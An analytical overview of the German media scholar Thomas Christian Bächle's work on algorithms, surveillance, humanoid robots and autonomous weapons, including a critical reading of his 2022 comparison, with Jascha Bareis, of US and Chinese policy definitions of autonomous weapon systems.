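# Thomas Christian Bächle on AI imaginaries, autonomous weapons and human–machine interaction

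## Bächle's career and his early work on algorithms and surveillance

Thomas Christian Bächle is a German media scholar who writes about algorithms, surveillance, robots and autonomous weapons. Across these subjects, he mostly asks what people take a technology to be and how that affects what they do. For example, he asks what a defence ministry achieves by calling a weapon "autonomous", whereas an engineer would ask whether the weapon can find its own target. He has done much of his work on weapons with others, above all Jascha Bareis, with whom he was giving talks on the subject by 2020.

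Bächle studied media studies, American language and literature, and political science at Bonn and Aberdeen, took a master's degree in digital media at Goldsmiths in London, and then wrote his doctorate in media studies at Bonn. He worked there as a research assistant from 2009 to 2018, according to *Thomas Christian Bächle, Dr*, his profile at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. His first conference papers, in 2011, were about how popular talk and medical practice make "HIV-positive identities" and about the cancer blogs of the theatre director Christoph Schlingensief. By 2012 he was lecturing on algorithmic trading. He was interested in how words and techniques turn someone into a certain kind of person before he began working on algorithms, and he kept that interest afterwards.

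Bächle led a research project on telemedicine until 2019 and was a guest professor at Humboldt University in Berlin in 2019/20. From January to October 2020 he was a fellow at the Cognitive Science Lab of Waseda University in Tokyo, with Japanese research funding. In April 2022 he also became managing editor of *Internet Policy Review*, an open-access academic journal, and a researcher in "Meaningful Human Control", a University of Bonn group that studies autonomous weapons. The group's name is also a slogan in the debate about these weapons, meaning that people should keep real control over the use of force. Nearly everyone in the debate invokes it, but there is no agreement on what it requires.

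He also used to head HIIG's Digital Society Research Programme. By August 2026, HIIG listed him as an associated researcher and described the headship in the past tense, without saying when it ended. It is less clear whether he still edits Internet Policy Review. The journal's profile, *Thomas Christian Bächle*, lists him as interim managing editor, but it also still lists him as co-head of the HIIG programme, so it is out of date on at least one point. In March 2026 he lectured on military AI at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg.

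### The computable human

Springer VS published Bächle's doctoral thesis as *Mythos Algorithmus* in October 2014, with a copyright date of 2015. The subtitle, *Die Fabrikation des computerisierbaren Menschen*, means roughly "the manufacture of the computable human".

*Mythos Algorithmus* starts from the common impression that intelligent machines and artificial life are dissolving the line between nature and technology, and with it any firm idea of what a human being is. According to the bookseller's description, Bächle's central thesis is that this impression comes from habits of knowing, perceiving and acting that belong to one particular historical culture. He calls this culture's logic the logic of the algorithm. An algorithm is ordinarily a fixed series of steps that leads from an input to a result. People who live by this logic explain human beings in technical terms, so humans and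 machines can easily start to look alike.

"Myth" here therefore means a model rather than a false story. People use the model to interpret everything: thinking, feeling and acting, the body, the self, life as such. Such a myth can be compatible with accurate observations, and calling the algorithm a myth does not mean denying that algorithms work. Bächle's third chapter is titled *Der algorithmisierte Mensch als Mythos der Gegenwart*, "the algorithmised human as a myth of the present". If the myth belongs to the present, people once explained themselves in other ways and could do so again.

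On this account, making a human being computable means describing a person in terms that a procedure can work on. For example, someone who sleeps badly might wear a watch that turns the night into a score out of a hundred (the example is not Bächle's). The score may be useful, but it depends on a decision about what sleep is, and after a few weeks the wearer may check the watch in the morning to find out how they slept. The word "manufacture" in the subtitle adds the point that somebody has to choose the measurements before a person becomes computable.

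For Bächle, the question of whether anyone can escape the logic of the algorithm arises only with sexual desire, pain and ecstasy. He had addressed a related subject in a 2013 conference paper on people who use social media as a means of destroying their bodies. Its title presents the practice as resistance to "the neoliberal logic of self-optimization".

It is a strange place to look for a way out, and it points to a weakness in the thesis. If people see every thought and feeling in the light of the algorithm, it is hard to name an observation that would count against the claim. Even pain is rated on a scale from one to ten. The argument is persuasive as an account of a strong tendency, but close to untestable as an account of how a whole culture sees everything.

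### From data to profiles

Two years later Bächle condensed the argument in *Digitales Wissen, Daten und Überwachung zur Einführung* (2016), an introduction to digital knowledge, data and surveillance published by Junius in Hamburg. Its four chapters cover algorithms, knowledge, data and surveillance, in that order. The order conveys part of his argument, that surveillance follows several choices people have already made about what counts as knowing something.

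In the chapter on data, which has the word "rhetoric" in its title, Bächle distinguishes between data, raw data, metadata (data about data, such as the time and place of a call) and facts. He questions the idea that large amounts of data amount to objective knowledge, which he calls the myth of big data. In a lecture at Bonn the same year, listed by HIIG, he more bluntly described big data as a "myth of omniscience" and an "instrument of power".

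The chapter on surveillance moves from "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through the data they leave behind, to "lateral surveillance", in which peers watch each other. It ends with profiling, which Bächle describes as producing "identity fictions" of a probable future. The phrase sums up his account of how data become knowledge about people. He explains the mechanism in a later essay on Verfassungsblog, *New Media, New Data and a Dark Foreboding* (2024).

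When a person searches, moves about or calls someone, a company records this as data. Software compares the record with those of other people, places the person near a group that shares certain markers, and calculates from what the group did before what the person will probably do next. The result is a statement about a group that exists only in the calculation, even though it reads like a statement about an individual. Bächle's example of such a group is "persons who behaved similarly in the past". The profiler then watches a bundle of gender, age, race, affiliations and habits. Bächle writes "in-dividual" with a hyphen to show that the indivisible person has been divided.

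A reader who signed as Laubeiter objected under the essay that social media companies use exactly this mathematics to predict and steer people quite successfully, and asked what was fictitious about it. The question is fair, given Bächle's wording. The best reply is probably that a group can be a statistician's invention and still be useful on average. Averages are good enough for an advertiser, but someone whom the police pick out because of a score has a stronger interest in whether the score is right about them. And when a company steers people as well as predicting what they do, its success is weaker evidence of how well it knew them in the first place.

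Bächle has warned against taking the power of these techniques for granted. In *Narrative der Überwachung*, an edited volume on stories about surveillance, Hauptmann, Hennig and Krah (2020) summarise his chapter as arguing that people usually attach quite traditional surveillance stories to digital technology. Because people imagine digital surveillance as all-knowing and manipulative, they consider predictive policing and similar methods especially effective, although these methods are by no means always reliable. Bächle asks for a self-critical look at such ideas, including those of surveillance scholars. This is one of the more useful points in his early work, because critics who warn that surveillance technology sees everything help its vendors promote it.

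### Observation, simulation, weapon

Verfassungsblog, a blog mainly about constitutional law, published the essay on 29 November 2024. The blog's publishing arm reprinted it in 2025 in *Eyes Everywhere*, a collection on surveillance and data retention under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The abstract of Bächle's *New Media, New Data and a Dark Foreboding* (2025) in that collection again describes a shift towards surveillance as a means of hybrid warfare.

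Observation is the familiar form, in which somebody looks at what people actually do. Bächle writes that from the 18th century on, surveillance was carried out mainly by states, and that much of its force came from uncertainty. In the standard example, the tapped telephone, callers could not know whether anyone was listening, and the possibility was enough to make them careful. Lawyers now call this a chilling effect.

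Surveillance becomes simulation when it is directed at people's future behaviour, as with the profile described above. Bächle connects this form with the large platforms, which collect data to make money and have no political aim as such. States also want the data, and he cites EU proposals to make messaging providers scan users' messages for illegal content.

His clearest example of surveillance as a weapon is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group. It gets into a phone, for instance through a messaging service, and collects contacts, messages and files. The firm offers it to governments for use against terrorism and crime, but a government can also use what it finds to threaten or blackmail a journalist or a political opponent. Because a government can buy the spyware, it doesn't need much of an intelligence service of its own to do this.

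Bächle's "dark foreboding" concerns the attempt to read what people feel. Companies that sell emotion analytics turn facial expressions, gestures and speech into data and infer an inner state from them, a commercial version of the computable human of his 2014 work. His main target is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which he describes as a way of converting visible muscle movements into emotions. The system itself only codes the movements, and inferring emotions from them is a further step. This distinction supports his criticism, because the inference depends on the assumption that people everywhere show the same feelings in the same way, and it leaves out the social situation.

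Bächle thinks the inference can do great harm even if it is mostly wrong. He adapts the Thomas theorem, a sociological rule that situations people define as real have real consequences. In his version, the programmers of surveillance techniques define what is real. If an authoritarian government believes that software can detect disloyalty behind a polite face, the people the software flags become suspects, whatever they felt. Bächle fears a return to criminal law that punishes attitudes instead of acts. He offers this as a premonition. He points to the large-scale use of emotion recognition in China, but he does not document a prosecution that rests on it.

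The case is a good example of what "performative" means, a term that matters in all his writing on weapons. Speech or policy is performative when it helps bring about what it appears only to describe. A label such as "disloyal" seems to describe somebody's state of mind, but once officials act on it, it determines how that person can live.

### From surveillance to autonomous weapons

The essay also connects Bächle's work on smartphones and big data to his writing about war. He cites press reports that Israel's Lavender system used surveillance data to identify Hamas operatives in Gaza. He argues that the technique comes from the platforms, which collect data, build profiles, calculate scores and make recommendations. In the military use, a high score marks a probable enemy instead of a probable customer.

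He then asks whether such surveillance should itself count as an "autonomous weapon", given how small the step from recommendation to decision can be. Under the common functional definition, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A system that recommends targets to an officer falls outside that definition as long as the officer really decides. It is instead part of military AI, which covers all military uses of AI, including data analysis. Bächle's question is fair in practice, since an officer who approves every recommendation within a few seconds exercises little judgment. But if a treaty used "autonomous weapon" this broadly, it would be hard to specify what the treaty forbids.

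Bächle also studies how loosely people use the term "autonomous weapon". He and Bareis used the word "signifier" in the title of their 2022 article on American and Chinese policy. A signifier is a word or image that carries meaning, and different speakers can give a flexible one different meanings. "Autonomous weapon" is very flexible, and people have applied it to landmines, combat drones and humanoid robot soldiers. A government that wants to sound responsible can define the term so narrowly that none of its own weapons qualify, while a campaigner who wants to raise the alarm can define it broadly enough to include them.

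The other term they need is "sociotechnical imaginary", which comes from Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and technology. It means a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that a society hopes to reach through science and technology. The vision needs institutions such as ministries, armies and research funders to sustain it, and it usually comes with a matching set of fears. The concept is closely related to the "myth" in Bächle's first book, but people draw on a myth in his sense to understand what they are rather than where they are supposed to be heading.

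The Geneva talks on AWS show how such a vision can shape policy before the weapon it depicts exists. States have held these talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. When they began, some ship-defence guns arguably already met the functional definition of AWS, which complicated the negotiations, but no army had the weapon that worried people most, one wholly beyond human control. Campaigners still demanded a ban on it. Some governments argued against a ban by citing more precise attacks and fewer civilian deaths, benefits that such weapons had yet to deliver.

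Bächle has explored these ideas in theoretical writing on machines and human control, a comparison of government documents, and an edited book that includes a study of Chinese state media.

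## Theoretical work on machine autonomy, human control and humanoid robots

In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for HIIG's blog, Bächle argues that it is largely useless to debate whether machines can be autonomous or only people can, because people start from different definitions, which makes their answers predictable.

Engineers call a system automatic if it reacts to a simple threshold, as a thermostat does, and automated if it follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance. They call it autonomous if it can find patterns in unfamiliar data and adapt to situations that nobody planned for step by step. Many machines are autonomous in this sense. Philosophers in the European tradition connect autonomy with free will and the rational subject. No machine meets that standard, and Bächle doubts that people fully meet it either.

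Bächle would rather ask how these systems change the way people relate to the world and to each other, so he treats autonomy as a relation. People can decide for themselves only because they have a language, a working body and laws that protect their freedom partly by limiting it. Machines likewise need electricity, sensors and maintenance. He adopts the view of the computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues that autonomy combines self-sufficiency with self-directedness, meaning freedom from outside control. Nothing has either in full, so "autonomous system" is strictly speaking a misnomer. What people call autonomy comes about when humans and machines act together.

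That is true, but it is also true of simple devices such as kettles. The relational view becomes useful once someone ranks the dependencies by importance. A drone may depend on a satellite link, a mechanic and an officer's consent, but a debate about control is mainly about the officer. Bächle's essay does not offer a way to rank them.

Bareis and Bächle apply the idea to war in their 2025 edited book, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. Their introduction describes "autonomy effects", which arise within social and material structures and do not belong to any one machine. Ukraine's artillery software GIS Arta, which they mention elsewhere, is a good example. It combines drone data, radar, satellite images and reports from observers with mobile phones. None of these finds and destroys a target alone, but to a gun crew that receives coordinates, the target may seem to have appeared by itself.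 Bareis and Bächle do not explain how to tell an autonomy effect from ordinary automation, so the term identifies a phenomenon without providing a theory of it.

Bächle says the usual terms for human control fit this view, although people often misread them as a scale of machine independence. A person is in the loop if they must start an action, on the loop if they can stop it, and out of the loop if the system does not need them, though someone usually still monitors it.

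If a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor presses a button, the sailor is "on the loop" (the example is not Bächle's). A sailor with two seconds to react has the same formal role as one with a minute, but far less control. The design of the controls also matters. HIIG's overview of this research, *Autonomy, autonomous systems and robots*, points out that screens and switches can give people ways to control a system or withhold them.

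"Meaningful human control" is meant to cover what the loop terms leave out, such as whether the person has enough time and information. Bareis and Bächle stress that people construct the phrase's meaning and then use it to decide what counts as proper oversight, so it does not simply describe a fact. They also cite the lawyer Noam Lubell, who says that anyone who wants better human control needs to explain why. They note that landmines have not prompted the same demand for oversight. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because campaigners against anti-personnel mines wanted to ban them entirely, and a 1997 treaty did so for the states that join it.

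### The human as a formality

Without agreement on what real control is, nominal control can easily take its place. Bareis and Bächle write that "the human" is a vital "but often only pro forma" point of reference. Debates about responsibility, intention and dignity rely on having a person to whom these can be attributed. They argue that an otherwise autonomous machine seems more legitimate as long as a person is formally present.

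They claim that this person often has little influence but still reassures people by being present. They assert this in a few sentences, without evidence. But a case elsewhere in their introduction fits the claim well, although they use it to show how automation multiplies enemies.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli forces reportedly used software called Lavender to score people in the Gaza Strip from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Bareis and Bächle warn that such scoring risks reducing a human life to "a probability score cleared for killing". Their account of the system relies mainly on a 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, for which Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously. Bächle also discusses Lavender in his surveillance essay.

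Even a fairly accurate system of this kind can produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 of a million adults are militants. The software flags 90% of the militants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It lists 27,000 militants and 48,500 other people, so almost two thirds of the names are wrong. Whoever reviews the list has to catch these errors.

One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding only a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must check targets independently. If the officer's account is accurate, human approval at that step was close to the formality Bareis and Bächle describe.

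However, someone also had to decide which score was high enough, and by lowering the cut-off, that person could add a great many names without looking at any of them. People still had a lot of control, but it lay with those who set the cut-off and the rules on civilian deaths. "Pro forma" describes the reviewing officer's role much better than the commanders', and a critic who says that the machine decided understates the commanders' responsibility.

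Military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how much a reviewing officer really decides. Bareis and Bächle cite Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI in 2018 to analyse drone footage. The public learned of Google's role only after the company's employees protested. An army that keeps such projects secret is unlikely to publish how long its officers spend on each target, so outsiders depend on sources like those who spoke to Abraham.

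Bareis and Bächle establish, as a point of logic, that a human can approve a strike without controlling it. How often this happens has to be measured. An army could insert known errors into a list of targets and compare how many its reviewers catch with 20 seconds per name and with ten minutes. To test whether a formal human role reassures the public, researchers could describe the same strike to two groups, mention an approving officer to only one, and compare the reactions.

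Many lawyers and officers would answer that a formal role is still worth having because it settles who is responsible. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with a remark by the American admiral Hyman Rickover that a person who delegates responsibility still has it.

This reply is good but incomplete. An officer who knows that a court may ask about a signature has a reason to refuse a doubtful target. But the law must also specify how careful the officer has to be. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, that standard is unsettled for soldiers who act on an AI's recommendation. If the standard is too strict for the time available, the officer takes the blame for a system that others designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

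The role can also harm the person who fills it. At the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), Tine Molendijk, Lonneke Peperkamp and Sofie van der Maarel drew on an earlier study of US Air Force drone personnel to compare people who fly armed drones remotely with people who would only supervise autonomous ones. They concluded that supervisors might feel less of the burden of life-or-death decisions, but other sources of moral distress would probably remain and new ones would appear.

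### Soldiers who see through machines

Bächle's work on augmented soldiers concerns technology that enhances the soldier's own body or senses, a closer connection than when a machine gives advice and a person judges it. Ruppert and Bork-Hüffer (2025), in *Embodied digital warfare*, criticize debates about autonomous weapons for often neglecting this connection. Armies have paid more attention to it. Bächle's examples include the German army's "Infanterist der Zukunft" (infantryman of the future), exoskeletons and augmented reality, which overlays computer images on what a person sees.

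In *The AI-Augmented Super Soldier*, Bächle (2026) proposes an account of thinking that starts from the interface, the point at which a person and a machine act on each other. "Interface" usually means a screen or a set of buttons between a user and a device. In his 2023 talk at the Asser Institute, Bächle adopted the interface theorist Branden Hookway's broader definition of an interface as a relation that exists only while two things are actively engaged with each other. On this definition, the relation begins before anyone takes on a formal role such as "operator".

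In the 2026 chapter, cognition is the continuous re-establishment of relations between a body and its environment. Looking, moving and reacting are part of a soldier's thinking rather than separate steps, so a device that changes how the soldier looks or moves also changes how the soldier thinks. Bächle's talk drew on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he relies on it as others rely on their brains. It also drew on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who describes forms of cognition that don't require consciousness and that people and machines can share.

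Bächle applies this to human agency (including decisions below the level of awareness and the gain or loss of skills), situational awareness and prediction. For example (again, not his example), a soldier might wear a visor that outlines armed people in red, see a red figure and shoot. The soldier is formally in the loop, since nothing happens until they pull the trigger. But if the visor has mistaken a broom for a rifle, the soldier may have no separate view to check it against, because the mistake is already part of what they see. If the visor also marks a doorway where someone will probably appear, the soldier aims before there is anything to judge. After a year with the visor, the soldier may be worse at telling brooms from rifles without it.

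This is the most useful part of Bächle's work on human control. The loop terms suggest that a machine proposes and a person checks, but when the machine also assists the person's perception, the check partly depends on the machine it is supposed to test. Bächle concludes cautiously that the approach calls into question what people assume when they speak of responsibility, control and rationality.

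Still, a person can remain in control when technology assists their perception. A pilot in thick cloud flies almost entirely by instruments. Aviation made this safe through tested instruments, backups and training, so that a pilot can notice when two instruments give different readings. For the soldier, too, the practical question is whether there is a second source of information and time to consult it. An engineer can examine that without deciding whether the visor is part of the soldier's mind.

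The theory fits findings that people misjudge their own part in assisted action. In a doctoral thesis at Munich, Villa found that augmentation technology, or even the belief that it was present, significantly affected people's behaviour and where they placed responsibility. According to Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, soldiers with a brain-computer interface may still feel in control after it has shaped their mental activity without their noticing. A soldier's sincere claim to have made a decision, or to have been made to act by the machine, would then be poor evidence of who was in control.

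### Humanoid robots as media

Bächle had worked for years on humanoid robots, a more sociable kind of interface, before he studied the soldier's visor. He has been developing a media theory of these robots for his habilitation, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies German academics for a professorship. In *Theorising Humanoid Robots as Media*, Bächle (2026) sets out four dimensions of such a theory.

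The starting premise is that AI is becoming a medium, and that humanoid robots are a special class of this medium. A medium in this sense comes between people and the world and shapes what reaches them, as print and television do. Someone who asks an AI about the news, for example, gets facts that have been selected and presented in a particular tone. Unlike a chatbot, a robot can also move around the room, look at someone and hand over a cup.

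A humanoid robot is also a social interface. In the 2023 essay, Bächle explains that gestures, facial expressions and body language bring emotion into interactions between humans and machines. People already know how to respond to a face, so they need no instructions. He calls the humanoid robot with social features the most autonomous artificial agent because it can form the widest range of relations with its surroundings. This fits badly with his argument that autonomy is not a property of a machine. Even if the number of relations were the right measure, software with access to someone's email and bank account might rank higher than a humanoid robot.

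The third dimension is the robot as what Bächle calls an "epistemological interface", through which new forms of knowledge become computable. People know how close to stand to a stranger or how firmly to shake a hand, but few could state it as a rule. To make a robot do these things, engineers have to turn them into sensor readings and calculations. Bächle had addressed this with the roboticists Peter Regier and Maren Bennewitz in *Sensor und Sinnlichkeit* (2017), whose subtitle includes the phrase "obsolescence of the implicit". This develops the idea of the "computable human" from his first book, except that engineers can now build a robot from the description and observe how it moves.

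"Obsolescence" seems too strong, since a robot that shakes hands acceptably may do so very differently from a person. Observing engineers at work can help settle how much of the implicit knowledge they capture. *The fabrication of humanoid robots* reports such observations of roboticists, who sketch a robot's movement through space by hand and work out the mathematics. Bächle's theory suggests what to look for in these observations, especially what the engineers leave out when they turn the sketch into an equation.

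Finally, robots are both objects and sources of imagination. People imagined artificial humans long before anyone could build one, and those stories influence what engineers attempt and what audiences expect. Each new robot gives people material for further stories. HIIG notes in its description of the project *A media theory of the humanoid robot* that ideas about AI often conflate the real technology with fiction about the future. The dimensions are a useful list of things to examine, but they do not predict which robots people will accept or how living with one affects them.

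### Simulated feelings, and Japan

Much of what people imagine about AI and robots concerns feelings. Bächle has written about emotion analytics software that analyses human faces, and about robots that have faces themselves. *Die Spur des simulierten Anderen* ("the trace of the simulated other"; Bächle, 2020) discusses humanoid robots and the imitation of emotion. In 2022, he spoke at the Deutsches Museum in Munich about "robot love" and non-human companions.

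In the 2023 essay, Bächle expects people to find it ever harder to tell whether they are dealing with another sentient being or with a machine "devoid of soul and mind". He argues that as this doubt grows, people lose part of the basis for informed decisions, and with it some of their autonomy. Experiments could test this fairly directly by checking whether people decide differently when they are unsure what they are talking to, and whether a clear label helps. A label may not be enough, because someone can know that a robot feels nothing and still hesitate to switch it off when it pleads.

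Bächle also asks how far such reactions depend on culture, and his habilitation compares Japanese and European interpretations of AI. The Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB) published interviews with Bächle and the researcher Nagai in which one of them, probably Bächle, recounts what a robot developer had experienced. Japanese visitors mostly enjoyed interacting with the machine, while Europeans tried to prove as quickly as possible that it wasn't really intelligent and felt nothing. The speaker describes the Japanese attitude as, "if you like", more inclusive. The speaker traces the European reflex to a European idea of the human being as a rational individual with a unique consciousness, and suspects that many European fears of AI have the same origin.

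The contrast is older than Bächle's project. Matsuzaki (2010) wrote that Europeans often see humanoid robots as a threat to a human-centred social order, while the main concern in Japan is peaceful coexistence, and linked this to Buddhist and Shinto thought. A government or a robot maker might also like to promote such a contrast. Bächle seems aware of this, since HIIG lists a 2021 talk of his on "the making of" Japanese robot culture, with the culture in quotation marks.

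One developer's impression of visitors is weak evidence about two cultures. The Japanese guests may have been politer, or more of the Europeans may have been journalists. To test whether culture explains the difference, researchers would have to show the same robot to comparable people in Japan and Europe and record what they do with it, including how many in each group try to catch it out.

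## The comparison of US and Chinese policy documents on autonomous weapons

Bächle looks most closely at how governments talk about autonomous weapons in *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (2022), written with Jascha Bareis. Bächle and Bareis compare US and Chinese policy documents and ask what each government gains from the way it uses the term. They conclude that both deliberately keep it ambiguous so that no treaty can restrict them.

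The comparison covers 38 documents, 25 American and 13 Chinese. Some are papers that the two states submitted to the CCW talks in Geneva, which began in 2013 according to the article. The rest are government papers since 2011, such as military strategies, a Pentagon directive and China's defence white papers. The Chinese side is thin, with three CCW papers against nine American ones. Neither author reads Chinese, so they chose documents that had a suitable translation. They argue that these documents suit a study of political signals because China directs them at allies and adversaries. That is reasonable, but the study can't show whether Chinese officers use the same definitions among themselves.

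Bächle and Bareis selected the documents' passages on military doctrine and the definition of AWS, and interpreted them as part of a sociotechnical imaginary, the future that a state publicly promises to reach through technology. They report no word counts or coding scheme. Bareis did most of the empirical research, according to the list of contributions in *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025), the dissertation that includes the article.

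### Three ways to define the weapon

Bächle and Bareis first review how scholars and officials have tried to define autonomous weapons. Some define autonomy as a property of the machine itself. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof, for instance, calls a weapon autonomous if it can independently select and engage targets, using information it has gathered and limits that people have programmed. But autonomy comes in degrees, hence the term "semi-autonomous", and there is no agreed point at which a weapon counts as autonomous.

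Other definitions classify weapons by how much control people keep, using the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Bächle and Bareis object that this describes how an army uses a weapon more than the weapon itself. If a crew had a sailor approve every burst from a gun in the morning and switched it to automatic in the afternoon, the same gun would change category.

The functional approach, now the most common, defines an autonomous weapon only by whether it selects and attacks targets by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls these two tasks the critical functions. Bächle and Bareis find this definition ambiguous too, because "selecting" can mean telling a soldier from a farmer or planning a whole series of strikes, and people disagree about when an attack begins.

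They conclude that no definition can settle the matter, because governments will interpret any wording to suit themselves. That is too strict a standard for definitions. Laws contain many vague terms, such as "reasonable", and courts manage to apply them. A definition of AWS is good enough if it separates the weapons people are worried about from other weapons.

### The gun and the drone

Neither government does well by that test. The Pentagon's directive of November 2012 uses the functional definition and includes weapons that an operator can override. In a CCW position paper of April 2018, China instead listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, people have no control and do not intervene at any point in the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

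Bächle and Bareis argue that the US threshold for calling a weapon autonomous is too low and the Chinese threshold is too high. Their example of a weapon that meets the US threshold is Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s. From a single mounting, it searches for a target, assesses the threat, fires, checks the result and stops firing. The table compares it with an invented drone that hunts tanks, learns from each encounter and has an abort switch.

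| Criterion | Phalanx in automatic mode | Learning drone with an abort switch |
|---|---|---|
| US: selects and engages targets without further human action | Yes | Yes |
| China: lethal | Yes | Yes |
| China: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Doubtful, since the crew can stop it | Doubtful, since the operator can stop it |
| China: nobody can stop it | No | No |
| China: kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No |
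| China: learns beyond human expectations | No | Possibly |

Both weapons are autonomous under the American definition and neither is under the Chinese one, assuming that a weapon must have all five characteristics. That assumption is reasonable because a rifle would otherwise qualify simply for being lethal. So neither definition distinguishes a gun from the 1980s from a machine whose behaviour may change over time. This is the strongest point in the article. China's list does mention learning, but it also requires that the device be impossible to stop, which rules out practically every real weapon. Bächle and Bareis call the idea of such a device absurd, since all machines depend on energy and infrastructure.

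China's definition could easily protect its weapons programme, because a ban on machines that nobody can stop would not require China to give up anything. The American definition is harder to explain this way. A ban on everything it covers would take Phalanx off American ships, and a government trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to choose that wording. Bächle and Bareis reply that a broad category makes new weapons look like a continuation of old ones that caused little controversy. That is possible, but if the American wording has a loophole, it is probably the term "semi-autonomous". The better evidence is in a footnote in their article about the LRASM, an anti-ship missile with a range of about 500 nautical miles. Official American papers call it semi-autonomous because people choose the target, while other experts consider it autonomous.

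The Pentagon distinguishes between the gun and the drone elsewhere in the same directive. It allows supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, as long as they do not select people as targets. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Rules often combine a broad definition with exceptions, and the criticism of the low bar leaves this out. But the review by senior officials is no substitute for a treaty, because the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

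### Two national self-portraits

Bächle and Bareis read the definitions alongside what each country has published about its place in the world. The American papers depict the United States as a leader under threat. A deputy defence secretary warned in 2015 that the country's technological lead was shrinking and that "we simply cannot allow that to happen". The Pentagon's later AI and data strategies present technology as the remedy. In a March 2018 paper for the CCW in Geneva, the United States added a humanitarian argument, suggesting that autonomous weapons could save lives by striking more accurately and making commanders more aware of nearby civilians.

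The way China presents itself changes over time. Bächle and Bareis begin with the "Three Warfares", a doctrine that the Communist Party and the armed forces announced in 2003. Psychological warfare aims to disrupt an opponent's decisions, and media warfare aims to win over public opinion at home and abroad. Legal warfare, or "lawfare", uses gaps and vague wording in the law to widen China's options and narrow its opponents'. The doctrine suited a country that could not match the United States weapon for weapon and hoped to invest in a few arms its enemy would fear most.

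The later papers are more confident. In 2016, 280 million people in China watched live as the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the government's 2017 AI plan called for a "first-mover advantage". The 2019 defence white paper combines a promise never to seek hegemony with firm claims to Taiwan and to maritime rights. China's position in Geneva was also mixed. In December 2017 China favoured preventive diplomacy to check a high-tech arms race, but four months later it warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might impede AI development.

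The descriptions of the two countries are recognisable, but the evidence behind them is uneven. Bächle and Bareis take the Three Warfares from other scholars, not from the 13 Chinese documents. Their summary of lawfare as "rule by law not rule of law" comes from a report that Stefan Halper wrote for an office of the Pentagon, so the US funded part of the evidence about its rival. The doctrine is real, but using it to interpret China's CCW papers is risky, because a reader who expects lawfare can take a vague paper as a deliberate loophole and a clear one as an attempt to bind the Americans.

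### From wording to intent

Bächle and Bareis claim that both states "deliberately" exploit ambiguity. Much of their evidence for a sharpening American tone comes from four documents they call "Congress papers", which they quote as statements by the US Congress or simply by the USA. But titles such as *Defense Primer* and *Background and Issues for Congress* belong to briefings by the Congressional Research Service, and a footnote in the article credits one of the four to that service. Its analysts inform members of Congress, but they don't set Pentagon policy, and Congress does not adopt what they write.

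This weakens several findings. For example, according to one of the briefings, "some analysts" see strategic ambiguity in China's position. Bächle and Bareis treat this remark as the first time the United States openly described the talks as a power play, but it is better evidence of what a researcher thought Congress should know.

Bächle and Bareis also see a carefully planned tightening of rhetoric in a change to one phrase in a US briefing. In the 2020 version, the United States might have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if "potential U.S. adversaries" did so. In the 2021 version, the phrase became "U.S. competitors". But an adversary is usually worse than a competitor, and the Pentagon data strategy they quote lists the two separately. The best argument for their reading is that dropping "potential" makes the rivalry sound more immediate. Still, the change is at least as likely to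 be a softening, or an editor's attempt to match the terms then in use.

They also argue that the United States weakened its standard for human control in 2022. According to that year's briefing, human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. This standard may well be too weak, but it had been about as weak since the 2012 directive, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and did not use "control" as its standard. The United States defended that choice in an August 2018 CCW paper on human-machine interaction, which is also among the 38 documents.

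The journal's *Correction* of December 2022 affects none of this. It fixed an email address, heading levels, the dates in a table caption, some spacing and cross-references. It did not correct the statement that the Pentagon's directive dates from 2011, or restore the missing opening words in a quotation of the American definition.

Without the briefings, the case for intent depends mainly on the definitions themselves, and there is a more innocent explanation for those, which is that autonomy is hard to define. In a 2019 study for the German think tank SWP, *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow wrote that it was completely unclear how to define individual degrees of autonomy. Robots are neither fully autonomous nor under complete human control, and assistance systems filter what operators see and prepare their decisions. One part of a network may choose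 the target while another fires. Air defences already select and engage targets on their own, so any functional definition will cover some old weapons. Dahlmann and Dickow, who had no arsenal to protect, ran into the same difficulties and preferred to speak of "weapon systems with autonomous functions".

In April 2018, the same month that China set out its five characteristics, Germany told the CCW that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was an "indispensable attribute" of autonomy. No weapon is self-aware, so the German definition was at least as hard to meet as China's. Bächle and Bareis mention it in a footnote as science fiction. They are also suspicious of Germany's support for voluntary rules, so they might suspect a motive here as well. But if an unrealistic definition counts as strategy whoever proposes it, we can't tell from the wording whether a government is being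 strategic or is confused.

In the introduction to the dissertation, Bareis attributes the confusion partly to strategic aims and partly to a lack of understanding among political decision-makers. This explanation is more convincing than the article's conclusion. Distinguishing the two causes would require other evidence, such as drafting records, interviews with delegates, or a definition that changed when a country's arsenal changed.

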